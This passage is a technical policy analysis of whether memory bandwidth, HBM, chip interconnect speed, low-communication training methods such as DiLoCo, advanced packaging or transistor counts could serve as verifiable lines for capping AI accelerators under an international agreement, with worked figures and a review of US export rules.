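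Buyers could also combine permitted chips. The RTX 5070 gaming card has a bandwidth of 0.67 terabytes a second, so five match the bandwidth of an H100, while matching its arithmetic speed for training took 16. Cards that share a model have to pass results to each other at every step, so the links between them also matter. But each card reads only its own part of the weights, so their bandwidths add up. A limit on bandwidth would therefore restrict generation even less effectively than a limit on arithmetic speed restricts training.

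A limit on bandwidth would need less frequent revision than a limit on speed. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips, measured with 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, or about 55 percent a year, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, or about 33 percent a year. Software reduces this advantage by cutting the amount of data a chip must read. Patel and Singh describe methods that shrink each weight from 16 bits to three or four with little loss of accuracy. At four bits, the chip reads a quarter as much data for each token and can generate text up to four times as fast. Another method, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced, shrinks the key-value cache to roughly a tenth of its size in the original design.

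### Whether inference hardware is a safe class

The comparison with reactor fuel would hold if chips that are good at generation were useless for building dangerous models. The H20 is merely slower at it. Ten thousand H20s at 40 percent utilisation would perform

10,000 × 1.48 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 5.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

and would reach the proposed training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than three weeks.

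Training also includes a great deal of generation. After pre-training, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Chips generate these attempts, called rollouts, token by token, just as they generate answers for users. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that generating rollouts took nearly 70 percent of total reinforcement learning time on average.

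Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If the software learns from every token it generates, generation accounts for at most a quarter of the operations. It still takes more than two-thirds of the time, because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle during generation. An agreement that counted only operations would therefore underestimate how much hardware generation occupies.

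As a rough calculation, suppose a round of reinforcement learning takes 100 hours on H100s, with 70 hours of generation limited by memory bandwidth and 30 hours of other work limited by arithmetic. On the same number of H20s, which are permitted as inference chips, the generation would take about 59 hours and the rest about 200. The whole round would take 2.6 times as long, compared with 6.7 times for pre-training. A developer with both kinds of chip would do better to generate the rollouts on H20s and use the H100s only for the other work. Its capped stock of H100s could then support up to three times as much reinforcement learning. The proportions in *EfficientRollout* come from particular models and machines, and large developers rarely publish their own, but inference chips would still be useful for training even if generation took a much smaller share of the time.

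Reactor fuel poses a similar problem. Plutonium forms in it, so inspectors must account for spent fuel as well as enrichment. If an agreement left inference chips unrestricted, inspectors would still need to know whether the text those chips generate goes to users or back into training.

Whether inference is harmless depends on what the parties fear. If they only want to stop anyone from creating more capable models, they can accept a lot of ordinary use. If they also fear what existing models can do, generation capacity is part of the danger, because it determines how many copies of a model can work at once and how long each can reason about a problem. American regulators take the second view. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies its memory controls partly by citing the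 use of AI in offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, which depend on running models as well as training them.

### HBM as a marker

An agreement could cap every chip that uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), instead of setting a number for the whole chip. A regulator might define that memory as the 2024 rule does, which controls exports of HBM stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth so that a designer could not escape the control by using more, smaller stacks. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

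There is a clear gap in bandwidth per unit area between high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and other types of memory. Ma and Patterson give the bandwidth of an HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, as 819 gigabytes a second. A stack covers a little more than a square centimetre, so it delivers roughly 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Each GDDR chip on an RTX 5090 delivers 112 gigabytes a second from a package of about 170 square millimetres, or less than 0.7 per square millimetre. The memory in phones and laptops is slower still for its size. An inspector in a memory factory could therefore separate HBM from the rest with little dispute over borderline cases.

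Civil users would lose little. Phones, laptops and games consoles do not contain HBM, and Ma and Patterson call it infeasible for mobile devices. It does appear in scientific supercomputers, some high-end network equipment and some programmable chips. AMD also sold a few gaming cards with HBM between 2015 and 2019, and the bureau allowed for some use in consumer electronics when it wrote the rule. An agreement could exempt these products or count them toward the cap, since they are few compared with AI accelerators. HBM is a more promising marker than any limit on node or speed because it covers the H100, the H20 and almost every other large accelerator with so little effect on civil users. Foundry rules already use it as one criterion among several.

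But the 2024 control applies only to memory that exporters ship separately. Once a factory has joined the memory stacks to a processor, the bureau judges the product by its TPP and performance density. A production cap would have to apply the memory bandwidth marker to the finished chip, and how well designers could manage without HBM would then matter.

### Accelerators without HBM

Some data-centre chips already use GDDR memory, including Nvidia's L20, L4 and the server version of the RTX PRO 6000. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR, to process long prompts while other chips generate the answers. It can use slower memory because processing the prompt, called prefill, is limited by computing speed rather than memory bandwidth.

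Most of the arithmetic in pre-training is also compute-bound, which is a serious problem for using memory bandwidth as the marker. A chip with an H100's speed and an RTX 5090's memory could perform about 550 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A training run would still keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy if each reading of the weights served several thousand tokens. The chip would hold less data, so a developer would have to spread a large model across more chips and send more traffic between them. It would still be reasonably good at pre-training, though poor at generating text. An agreement that capped only HBM chips would not cover it, even though most proposals are meant to restrict pre-training.

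Other designers have turned to LPDDR because it is cheaper and holds more. In October 2025 Qualcomm announced the AI200, which has 768 gigabytes of LPDDR on each card, and Intel announced a data-centre GPU with 160 gigabytes. Both companies presented these as inference hardware. According to Ma and Patterson's comparison of memory types, one stack of HBM4, the newest generation, delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second and draws 40 watts, while an LPDDR module delivers 51 gigabytes a second and draws 3 watts. Matching the stack's bandwidth therefore takes 32 modules and 96 watts, but the modules would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for the stack. An owner who wants to store large models and doesn't need the fastest answers can accept that trade-off.

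The rising price of HBM also encourages designers to look for alternatives. The price for a given capacity or bandwidth rose by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Ma and Patterson, while standard DRAM had been getting cheaper until a general shortage raised memory prices in 2026. A cap on HBM chips would give designers another reason to look for alternatives.

Designers can also avoid external memory for much of the work by using SRAM, fast memory built into the processor die. According to Patel and Singh, one access to external DRAM uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip uses only a few. The first chip from the American company Groq had 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes a second, more than 20 times that of an H100's HBM. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Holding the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-weight model would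 require 70 of these chips, or roughly a whole wafer. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew SRAM, and that both Groq and Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, later had to add external DRAM.

In March 2026 Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, presented the Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that Samsung makes on a 4 nm process, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* reports that Nvidia plans to use Groq chips with its Vera Rubin systems, which it cannot sell in China. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Nvidia was also preparing Groq chips for China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called that report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing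 a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026).

The January 2026 bandwidth ceiling would do little to restrict such a chip, because it counts only traffic between the processor and DRAM. The first Groq chip's internal memory bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second would count as zero, though the TPP ceiling would still apply. Regulators could try to add SRAM to the definition, but every modern processor contains some, and a few of AMD's server processors have more than a gigabyte, several times as much as the first Groq chip.

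Neither the American density limit of 2024 nor the 2026 ceiling would count high-bandwidth flash, a newer type of memory, because it is not DRAM. It stacks the kind of storage found in phones and memory cards the way HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson expect one stack to hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM, and to deliver data just as fast. Flash also wears out after a limited number of writes. Inference leaves a model's weights unchanged, but training rewrites them at every step, so a chip that kept its weights in flash would be physically unsuited to training. Ma and Patterson add that such a chip would still need some ordinary DRAM for data that changes often, and an owner who fitted enough of it could train in that memory instead.

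## Testing interconnect speed as the line

Buyers can get around limits on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth by combining permitted chips until together they match a restricted one. A limit on interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, would restrict this combining. The United States tried such a limit in October 2022 and dropped it a year later. Researchers have since trained large models on groups of chips connected only by the internet, so a threshold has to account for training methods that need far less communication than the usual ones.

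### What chips send each other during training

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list with one number per model weight showing how to change that weight. A large model needs many chips, and a course from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) compares several ways developers divide the work among them.

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients to keep the copies identical. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer of the model. Each chip calculates part of the layer's output, called activations, and needs the other parts before the next layer can start. Argonne's course advises keeping this exchange inside one server. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, so a chip only passes activations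 to the next one and receives gradients back. Developers often divide the stored weights, also called parameters, among chips as well, and each chip then receives the parameters it lacks just before it needs them.

The table gives each link's typical speed in each direction and the time it needs to send the gradients of a model with 8 billion weights. The gradients take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

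| Link | Gigabytes per second | Time to send 16 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100, inside a server | 450 | 0.04 seconds |
| Network card, between servers | 50 | 0.3 seconds |
| Business internet line, 10 gigabits a second | 1.25 | 13 seconds |
| Home internet upload, 60 megabits a second | 0.0075 | 36 minutes |

A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation take about half a second to process a batch of 4 million tokens with this model. Over network cards, they can send most of the gradients while still calculating. Over the business line, they would wait 13 seconds after every half-second of work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out an extreme case, a model with 671 billion weights trained by ordinary data parallelism over home connections. Each step would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

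Tensor parallelism needs even faster links. Suppose eight H100s share a model with 72 billion weights in 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token. Each layer requires four exchanges, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. With the usual method, a chip sends 1.75 times the layer's output in each exchange:

80 × 4 × 8,192 × 2 bytes × 1.75 ≈ 9.2 megabytes per token

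The eight chips need about 0.14 milliseconds for the arithmetic on one token. Sending 9.2 megabytes takes 0.02 milliseconds over NVLink, 0.18 over a network card and more than 7 over the business line.

### The American limit of 600 gigabytes a second

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its processing speed reached 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and its links to other chips, excluding memory, could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in both directions combined. The 600 figure matches the NVLink speed of the A100, and the processing speed threshold also seems to be based on that chip.

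Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800. They had the same TPP as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia cut their NVLink bandwidth to 400 gigabytes a second, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. Both were legal to export without a licence.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, according to the technical report it published in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token. Training takes about six operations per weight used, so for 14.8 trillion tokens the total is

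6 × 37 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is more than three times the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. DeepSeek's chips did it in less than two months.

DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower links in several ways. They used pipeline parallelism instead of tensor parallelism, which would have put the most traffic on NVLink. They spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers but sent each token to no more than four servers. A token crossed the network once for each server, then reached the right chip over NVLink. On every H800, 20 of the 132 processing blocks handled communication. The engineers also paired two portions of the batch so that a chip could calculate with one while sending the other.

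These measures took skilled engineering and some of each chip's capacity. DeepSeek did not publish the same run on H100s, so the exact loss of performance is unknown, but it was probably modest. V3's pre-training used about 2.66 million chip-hours, which implies that each chip averaged 344 trillion operations a second, or 35 percent of its rated 16-bit speed. That percentage slightly overstates how efficiently the chips were used, because V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

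The rule also did not restrict the network between servers, so DeepSeek could still use network cards that carry 50 gigabytes a second. Its training run is evidence about the effect of a moderate cut to one kind of link, but it provides little evidence about a severe cut to all of them.

Both of Nvidia's substitutes have a TPP above 4,800, so they fell under the rule when performance density replaced interconnect speed in October 2023. According to Mondaq, sellers also had to notify the government before exporting some chips that stayed under the new limit but went against the rule's original purpose. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has the same NVLink speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes a second, since the new thresholds did not include interconnect speed.

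### A lower limit on each chip

A stricter version of the 2022 limit would affect consumers little at first. Phones, laptops and consoles have nothing like NVLink, and Nvidia removed it from its gaming cards in 2022. The limit would have to be combined with a threshold for computing speed. Otherwise it would also cover network switches, which have faster links than any accelerator. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switch, for example, carries 51.2 terabits (6,400 gigabytes) a second.

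But a gaming card has to exchange data with the rest of the computer. The RTX 5090's connector carries 64 gigabytes a second each way, or 128 under the 2022 rule, which adds the two directions together. A limit below 128 would start to affect gaming cards, and any chip just under the limit could use the same connector to exchange data with other chips.

Pipeline parallelism needs far less than 128. Suppose a developer divides the 72-billion-weight model among 20 chips with the H100's speed, four layers to a chip. Each chip needs about 0.055 milliseconds for the arithmetic on one token. For each token it sends 16 kilobytes of activations forward and 16 kilobytes of gradients back:

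33 kilobytes / 0.055 milliseconds ≈ 0.6 gigabytes per second

The chip receives as much as it sends, so its total traffic is about 1.2 gigabytes a second, a hundredth of what the gaming card's connector can carry. If several such groups train copies of the model, each chip must also average 7.2 gigabytes of gradients with its counterparts at every step. At 64 gigabytes a second, the averaging takes a fraction of a second.

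Real pipelines are less efficient than this, because chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch. Each chip also needs enough memory for its share of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight, its gradient and the records that the training software keeps, so four layers need about 58 gigabytes, but an RTX 5090 has only 32. Its small memory is a bigger obstacle to training large models than its slow links, and a designer of permitted accelerators could add more memory. A limit on each chip's links that is loose enough to allow gaming cards would therefore do little more than inconvenience developers.

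### DiLoCo and low-communication training

An agreement could instead limit the links between groups of chips, such as servers or data centres. Low-communication training threatens such a limit. Its best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the idea grew out of federated learning, in which many phones or computers train a shared model without sending their data to a central server.

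DiLoCo repeats the following round until training ends:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, in the ordinary way. These are the inner steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarises everything it has learned in the round.
4. The sites send each other these differences and average them.
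5. The software uses the average to update the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result. This is the outer step.

In symbols, with M sites, θ for the shared weights at the start of the round and θ<sub>m</sub> for the weights at site m after its inner steps, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ<sub>m</sub>)

The simplest outer step replaces θ with θ − Δ, which is the same as averaging the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also moves partly in the direction of earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging.

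With DiLoCo, a site training the 8-billion-weight model with 500 inner steps per round sends 16 gigabytes once per round. With ordinary data parallelism, it sends 16 gigabytes after every step, or 8,000 gigabytes over 500 steps. If each step takes half a second and each site has a 10-gigabit line, a site using DiLoCo calculates for about four minutes, then needs 26 seconds to send its difference and receive the average, so its chips are busy about 90 percent of the time. Under ordinary data parallelism, the same site would spend more than three and a half hours waiting for every four minutes of work.

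Later versions reduce the waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights one portion at a time while the chips continue to train, so a site doesn't need the capacity to send them all at once at the end of the round. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a separate program running on ordinary processors collects updates from whichever sites are ready, so a slow or broken site no longer holds up the others.

### Training runs across separate sites

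The largest published run of this kind in early 2026 was Covenant-72B. Up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, trained a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. An automatic check tested each site's update and excluded any that did not improve the model.

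The sites exchanged updates after every 30 inner steps and compressed them heavily. From each block of 4,096 values, a site sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. It saved the remainder and added it to later updates. Without compression, an update at 32 bits per weight would come to 288 gigabytes. With it, the size is

72 × 10<sup>9</sup> × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 2 gigabytes

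which is 146 times smaller. Since the sites also communicated 30 times less often than in ordinary training, each sent about 4,400 times less data in total.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of calculation and 70 seconds of communication per round, so the chips were training about 94.5 percent of the time. They give the connection speeds as at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Those speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds, because downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 19 other sites at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. The chips would then be training less than 70 percent of the time, which would have slowed the run but not stopped it. The limits may apply to each of a site's eight chips separately, which would fit the reported 70 seconds.

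Covenant-72B answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent. LLaMA-2 did better on some other tests, and the two models' training data differed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the slow links reduced performance. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, considers Covenant-72B comparable to a standard model of 2023 or 2024.

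Google has run better-controlled comparisons with smaller models. Douillard and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights both on eight separate groups of chips and with ordinary data parallelism, and the results matched at every size. A blog post on the same work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), reports average benchmark scores of 64.1 percent for the new method and 64.4 for the ordinary one. In simulations with eight data centres, the new method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. One draft treaty treats links of more than 25 gigabits a second as a sign that separate machines form one cluster, and the links Google used were well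 below that speed.

Some headline figures mean less than they seem to. The DiLoCoX project trained a model with 107 billion weights, but 0G, a company that promotes the work, acknowledges that the run lasted only 4,000 steps and used a 1-gigabit link simulated in software.

The next table compares the total computation used in training runs. Each of the first four figures is six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of tokens. The last is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in 2025.

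| Run | Where it took place | Weights | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites, over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience | Several sites, over the internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 sites, over the internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One cluster of H800s | 671 billion, 37 billion in use | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1/150 |
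| Grok 4 | xAI's data centres | Not public | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 |

INTELLECT-1, which finished in 2024, used a simpler version of DiLoCo, and its chips were training 82 percent of the time. Covenant-72B did almost eight times as much computation with higher utilisation. It was far smaller than a frontier run, but it reached almost half of the 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Scher and colleagues propose as a limit. With two and a half times as many sites, it could have passed that limit in roughly the same time.

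### Distributed training with fast links

Large companies can spread training over distant sites and still use ordinary synchronisation, because they can afford dedicated fibre. NVIDIA tested this with a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 GPUs, split between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at more than 96 percent of single-site speed.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* extends the idea to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites. The run would total 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's, and train a model with 72 trillion weights. Each step would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for synchronisation. Light needs about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and a link of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic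 cable, could send the gradients in the rest of that quarter-second. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the data centres and their servers.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can find enough power, since distant sites require more permits and add more points of failure. But if an agreement restricted the size of data centres, the cost of fibre would not discourage a rich developer from building several smaller ones.

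### Whether slow links still hold developers back

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies training across their own distant clusters from communities pooling chips over the internet, two developments often confused in debates. Most of the enthusiasm concerns the second. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, which sells this kind of training, says there is "no core technical blocker", although it also says internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre. An opinion piece, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), goes further, claiming that no major objection still holds. It cites a run in June 2026 in which Pluralis trained an 8-billion-weight model on thousands of mixed GPUs, some of them in gaming computers.

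Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is more cautious, because ordinary training requires chips to update each other several times a second. The low-communication alternative has three drawbacks that support this caution.

One is that each additional site learns less efficiently. Citing a scaling study of DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation, so that the developer needs 1.5 times as much for an equally good model. If the penalty grows by the same factor with every further eightfold increase, then for N sites

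extra computation needed = 1.5<sup>log<sub>8</sub> N</sup>

This gives a factor of about 1.8 for 20 sites and 6 for 10,000. Google's results look better, but they don't necessarily contradict the estimate, because a 1.5-fold difference in computation can change benchmark scores too little to distinguish from noise. Nobody has tested the formula with thousands of sites or with frontier-size models.

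DiLoCo makes communication between sites rare, but it also requires every site to have enough memory for a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, the 72-billion-weight model needs about 1.15 terabytes, which is why Covenant's participants needed eight B200s with fast links between them. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or at least 200 H100s at every site. Pluralis avoids this by dividing the model itself among sites and compressing the activations up to a hundredfold. This gets easier with larger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the arithmetic. So far, the published results only cover models of up to around 8 billion weights.

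Finally, somebody has to assemble the chips. Epoch AI sees this as the main constraint on training over the internet, and expects much larger runs to be technically possible. The computation used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will continue. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's could fund a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but few projects attract that much money. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

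That forecast concerns volunteers and small companies. A government trying to evade an agreement would not need to recruit participants, because it could buy hundreds of thousands of permitted chips and install them in its own buildings. It would still face the efficiency and memory penalties, but needing roughly twice as much computation would not stop it. Scher and Thiergart expect evasion to be covert and widely distributed, and say inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

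Fast links probably matter most for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data becomes a serious constraint above 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations even with the best current hardware, unless developers can use much larger batches. That limit is about 40 times the size of Grok 4's training run, so slower links would have to lower it a great deal before they constrained the training of models like today's.

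Reinforcement learning depends even less on fast links. The machines that generate rollouts receive a copy of the model and send back text, which takes up little space. They can keep working with a version that is a few updates old. INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run in 2025, used more than 800 separate machines this way. Epoch AI reports that generation took four times as much computation as training, so most of the work needed no fast connection between sites.

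### Capping the traffic of a group

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could instead let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict the group's connection to the outside, so that it can send answers to users but not gradients to other groups. They consider this one of the more promising ways to verify that a data centre isn't taking part in a large training run.

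Measurements from Covenant-72B suggest a usable gap between the bandwidth needed to run a model and the bandwidth needed to train one. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 40 kilobytes of text, or 0.3 megabits, each second. Each Covenant site uploaded an average of 12 megabits a second and downloaded many times more. Under a cap of 1 megabit a second, a site would need more than four hours to send one compressed update and more than three days to download the other sites' updates. The cap would also slow reinforcement learning, because a fresh copy of the 72-billion-weight model would take 13 days to arrive.

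Better compression and longer rounds would narrow the gap. DiLoCo reported only a small drop in performance with 500 inner steps per round. Covenant used 30, and nobody has combined rounds as long as DiLoCo's with Covenant's level of compression in a large run. Inspectors would also have to keep checking every cable, since an owner could remove the restriction by plugging in another. The cap would apply to a data centre in operation, so a factory inspector could not check compliance by examining a finished chip.

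## Testing packaging and transistor count as the line

A factory inspector can see how a packaging plant joins dies and memory, and can estimate how many transistors the finished package holds, but cannot see how a data centre will later connect the chips. Almost every leading accelerator uses advanced packaging, and since January 2025 American export rules have used transistor counts to help decide which chips a foundry may ship without a licence. Either property could distinguish capped chips, provided that few phones, laptops and games consoles share it.

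### How an interposer works

An interposer is a thin slab of silicon that carries fine wiring and usually has no transistors. The packaging plant places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on it. Tiny solder balls called microbumps connect each die to the interposer's wiring. Vertical channels through the silicon lead down to an ordinary package base, which connects to the circuit board.

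HBM needs an interposer or something like it because it sends data over a very large number of wires. Each stack in an H100 has 1,024 data wires, and the chip uses five stacks, so there are 5,120 in all. At the chip's total bandwidth, each wire carries

3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes × 8 / 5,120 ≈ 5.2 billion bits per second

The RTX 5090 gaming card has 512 data wires to its GDDR memory, and each carries about 28 billion bits a second. A circuit board doesn't have room for ten times as many wires that fast, but an interposer does. Its wires also use less energy per bit because they are only a few millimetres long.

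Designers also use this kind of packaging to build processors larger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia's B200 consists of two dies, each close to that maximum size, which exchange data so quickly that software treats them as one chip.

TSMC's CoWoS process comes in several versions, which would complicate a legal definition. The H100 sits on a single slab of silicon, called a silicon interposer. For the B200, TSMC uses a moulded layer with small silicon bridges embedded only where dies need dense connections. Intel's EMIB process puts similar bridges into the package base. A treaty that named only silicon interposers would cover the H100 but could miss the B200.

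### Other products with advanced packaging

A few specialised products also combine logic dies with HBM. Broadcom's Jericho chips, which direct traffic in large networks, use HBM to hold data when a link is congested. Some programmable chips, whose circuits the buyer can rearrange, use it too. Their maker Xilinx, now part of AMD, was TSMC's first CoWoS customer. Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, has four HBM stacks.

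An agreement could exempt these few products, but a definition that covered all advanced packaging would cause much more trouble because it would include consumer processors. Intel's Meteor Lake laptop processors join several dies on a silicon base, with connections 36 micrometres apart. The connections under an HBM stack are about 55 micrometres apart, so a limit based on connection spacing would cover the laptop processors before the AI accelerator. Apple joins two dies with a silicon bridge in its largest desktop chips, and AMD stacks extra memory directly onto some gaming processors.

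The definition would therefore have to specify packaging that joins logic to HBM, and it would then have the same gaps as a limit on HBM itself. Groq's chips and Qualcomm's AI200 could fall outside it because neither uses HBM. Packaging does have an advantage on the upgrade test, because adding HBM to a finished chip would require a specialised plant, whereas an owner can undo a software restriction.

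### CoWoS capacity in 2026

Packaging may be more useful for limiting quantities, because accelerators take up most of the capacity. TSMC does not publish a full breakdown by customer. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that customers would need about one million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging in 2026:

| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 595,000 | 60 percent |
| Broadcom, largely for Google's TPUs | 150,000 | 15 percent |
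| AMD | 105,000 | 10 percent |
| Others, including Amazon, Marvell and MediaTek | about 150,000 | 15 percent |

TSMC would do most of this packaging, and outsourced assembly and test companies such as ASE and Amkor would do some. Later trade-press estimates put TSMC's capacity at 110,000 to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which suggests the forecast was somewhat low.

One wafer yields roughly 29 packages the size of an H100 or 16 the size of a B200. A cap of one million B200s a year would therefore correspond to about 62,500 wafers, or 6 percent of the forecast. Wafer count also tracks computing power fairly well across these two generations. A wafer of H100s has a combined TPP of about 459,000 (29 × 15,824), and a wafer of B200s about 576,000 (16 × 36,000), only a quarter more.

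The relationship does not hold for the next generation. Nvidia's Rubin has almost four times the TPP of a B200 in a somewhat larger package, so negotiators would have to keep lowering a cap on wafers to limit total computing power. Inspectors would also need to know what each wafer was for, since a plant could use the same lines for network chips.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

The nearest existing attempt to sort chips at the factory is the foundry rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025. If a foundry or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip belongs to the upper tier of controlled accelerators and was designed for data centres. The exporter then needs a licence for any destination, unless someone BIS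 trusts rebuts the presumption.

| Who vouches for the chip | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The designer | It is on the agency's approved list, or qualifies as "authorized" |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and the chip is below the transistor limit |
| An OSAT on the approved list | It packages the chip, and the chip is below the transistor limit |

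The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package, with or without HBM. For a chip without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029. The rule's explanatory text gives no separate figure for 2028. Exceeding the limit does not make a chip illegal, but its transistor count can no longer be used to clear it.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Sony and, less obviously, Boeing and the payments company Block. Another 24 companies were approved packagers. Authorized designers must have headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also let the foundry report their orders to the agency every quarter. A questionnaire about each of these customers covers, for instance,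 whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

The authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply to join the approved list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline to 31 December. After that date, applicants can remain authorized for 180 days.

BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 additional licence applications a year, because most of the foundries' revenue came from designers who could use an exemption. That would explain how a presumption could cover almost every modern logic chip without stopping the trade in phones.

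### Why the agency counts transistors

American rules define a controlled chip by its performance, but a foundry often has trouble determining it. A customer may misstate it. The foundry's contract may forbid its engineers to analyse the design file, and even with the file they may struggle to work out how fast the chip will run. BIS therefore chose two properties that are easier to verify. A foundry knows which process node it used, and it can check the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

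An earlier warning sign also used transistor count. From October 2023, a foundry was supposed to investigate an order if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could still meet the performance thresholds, and the warning sign did not cover them. Nvidia's L4, for example, has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM, but its TPP of 1,940 on a 294-square-millimetre die gives a performance density of 6.6, enough for the upper tier.

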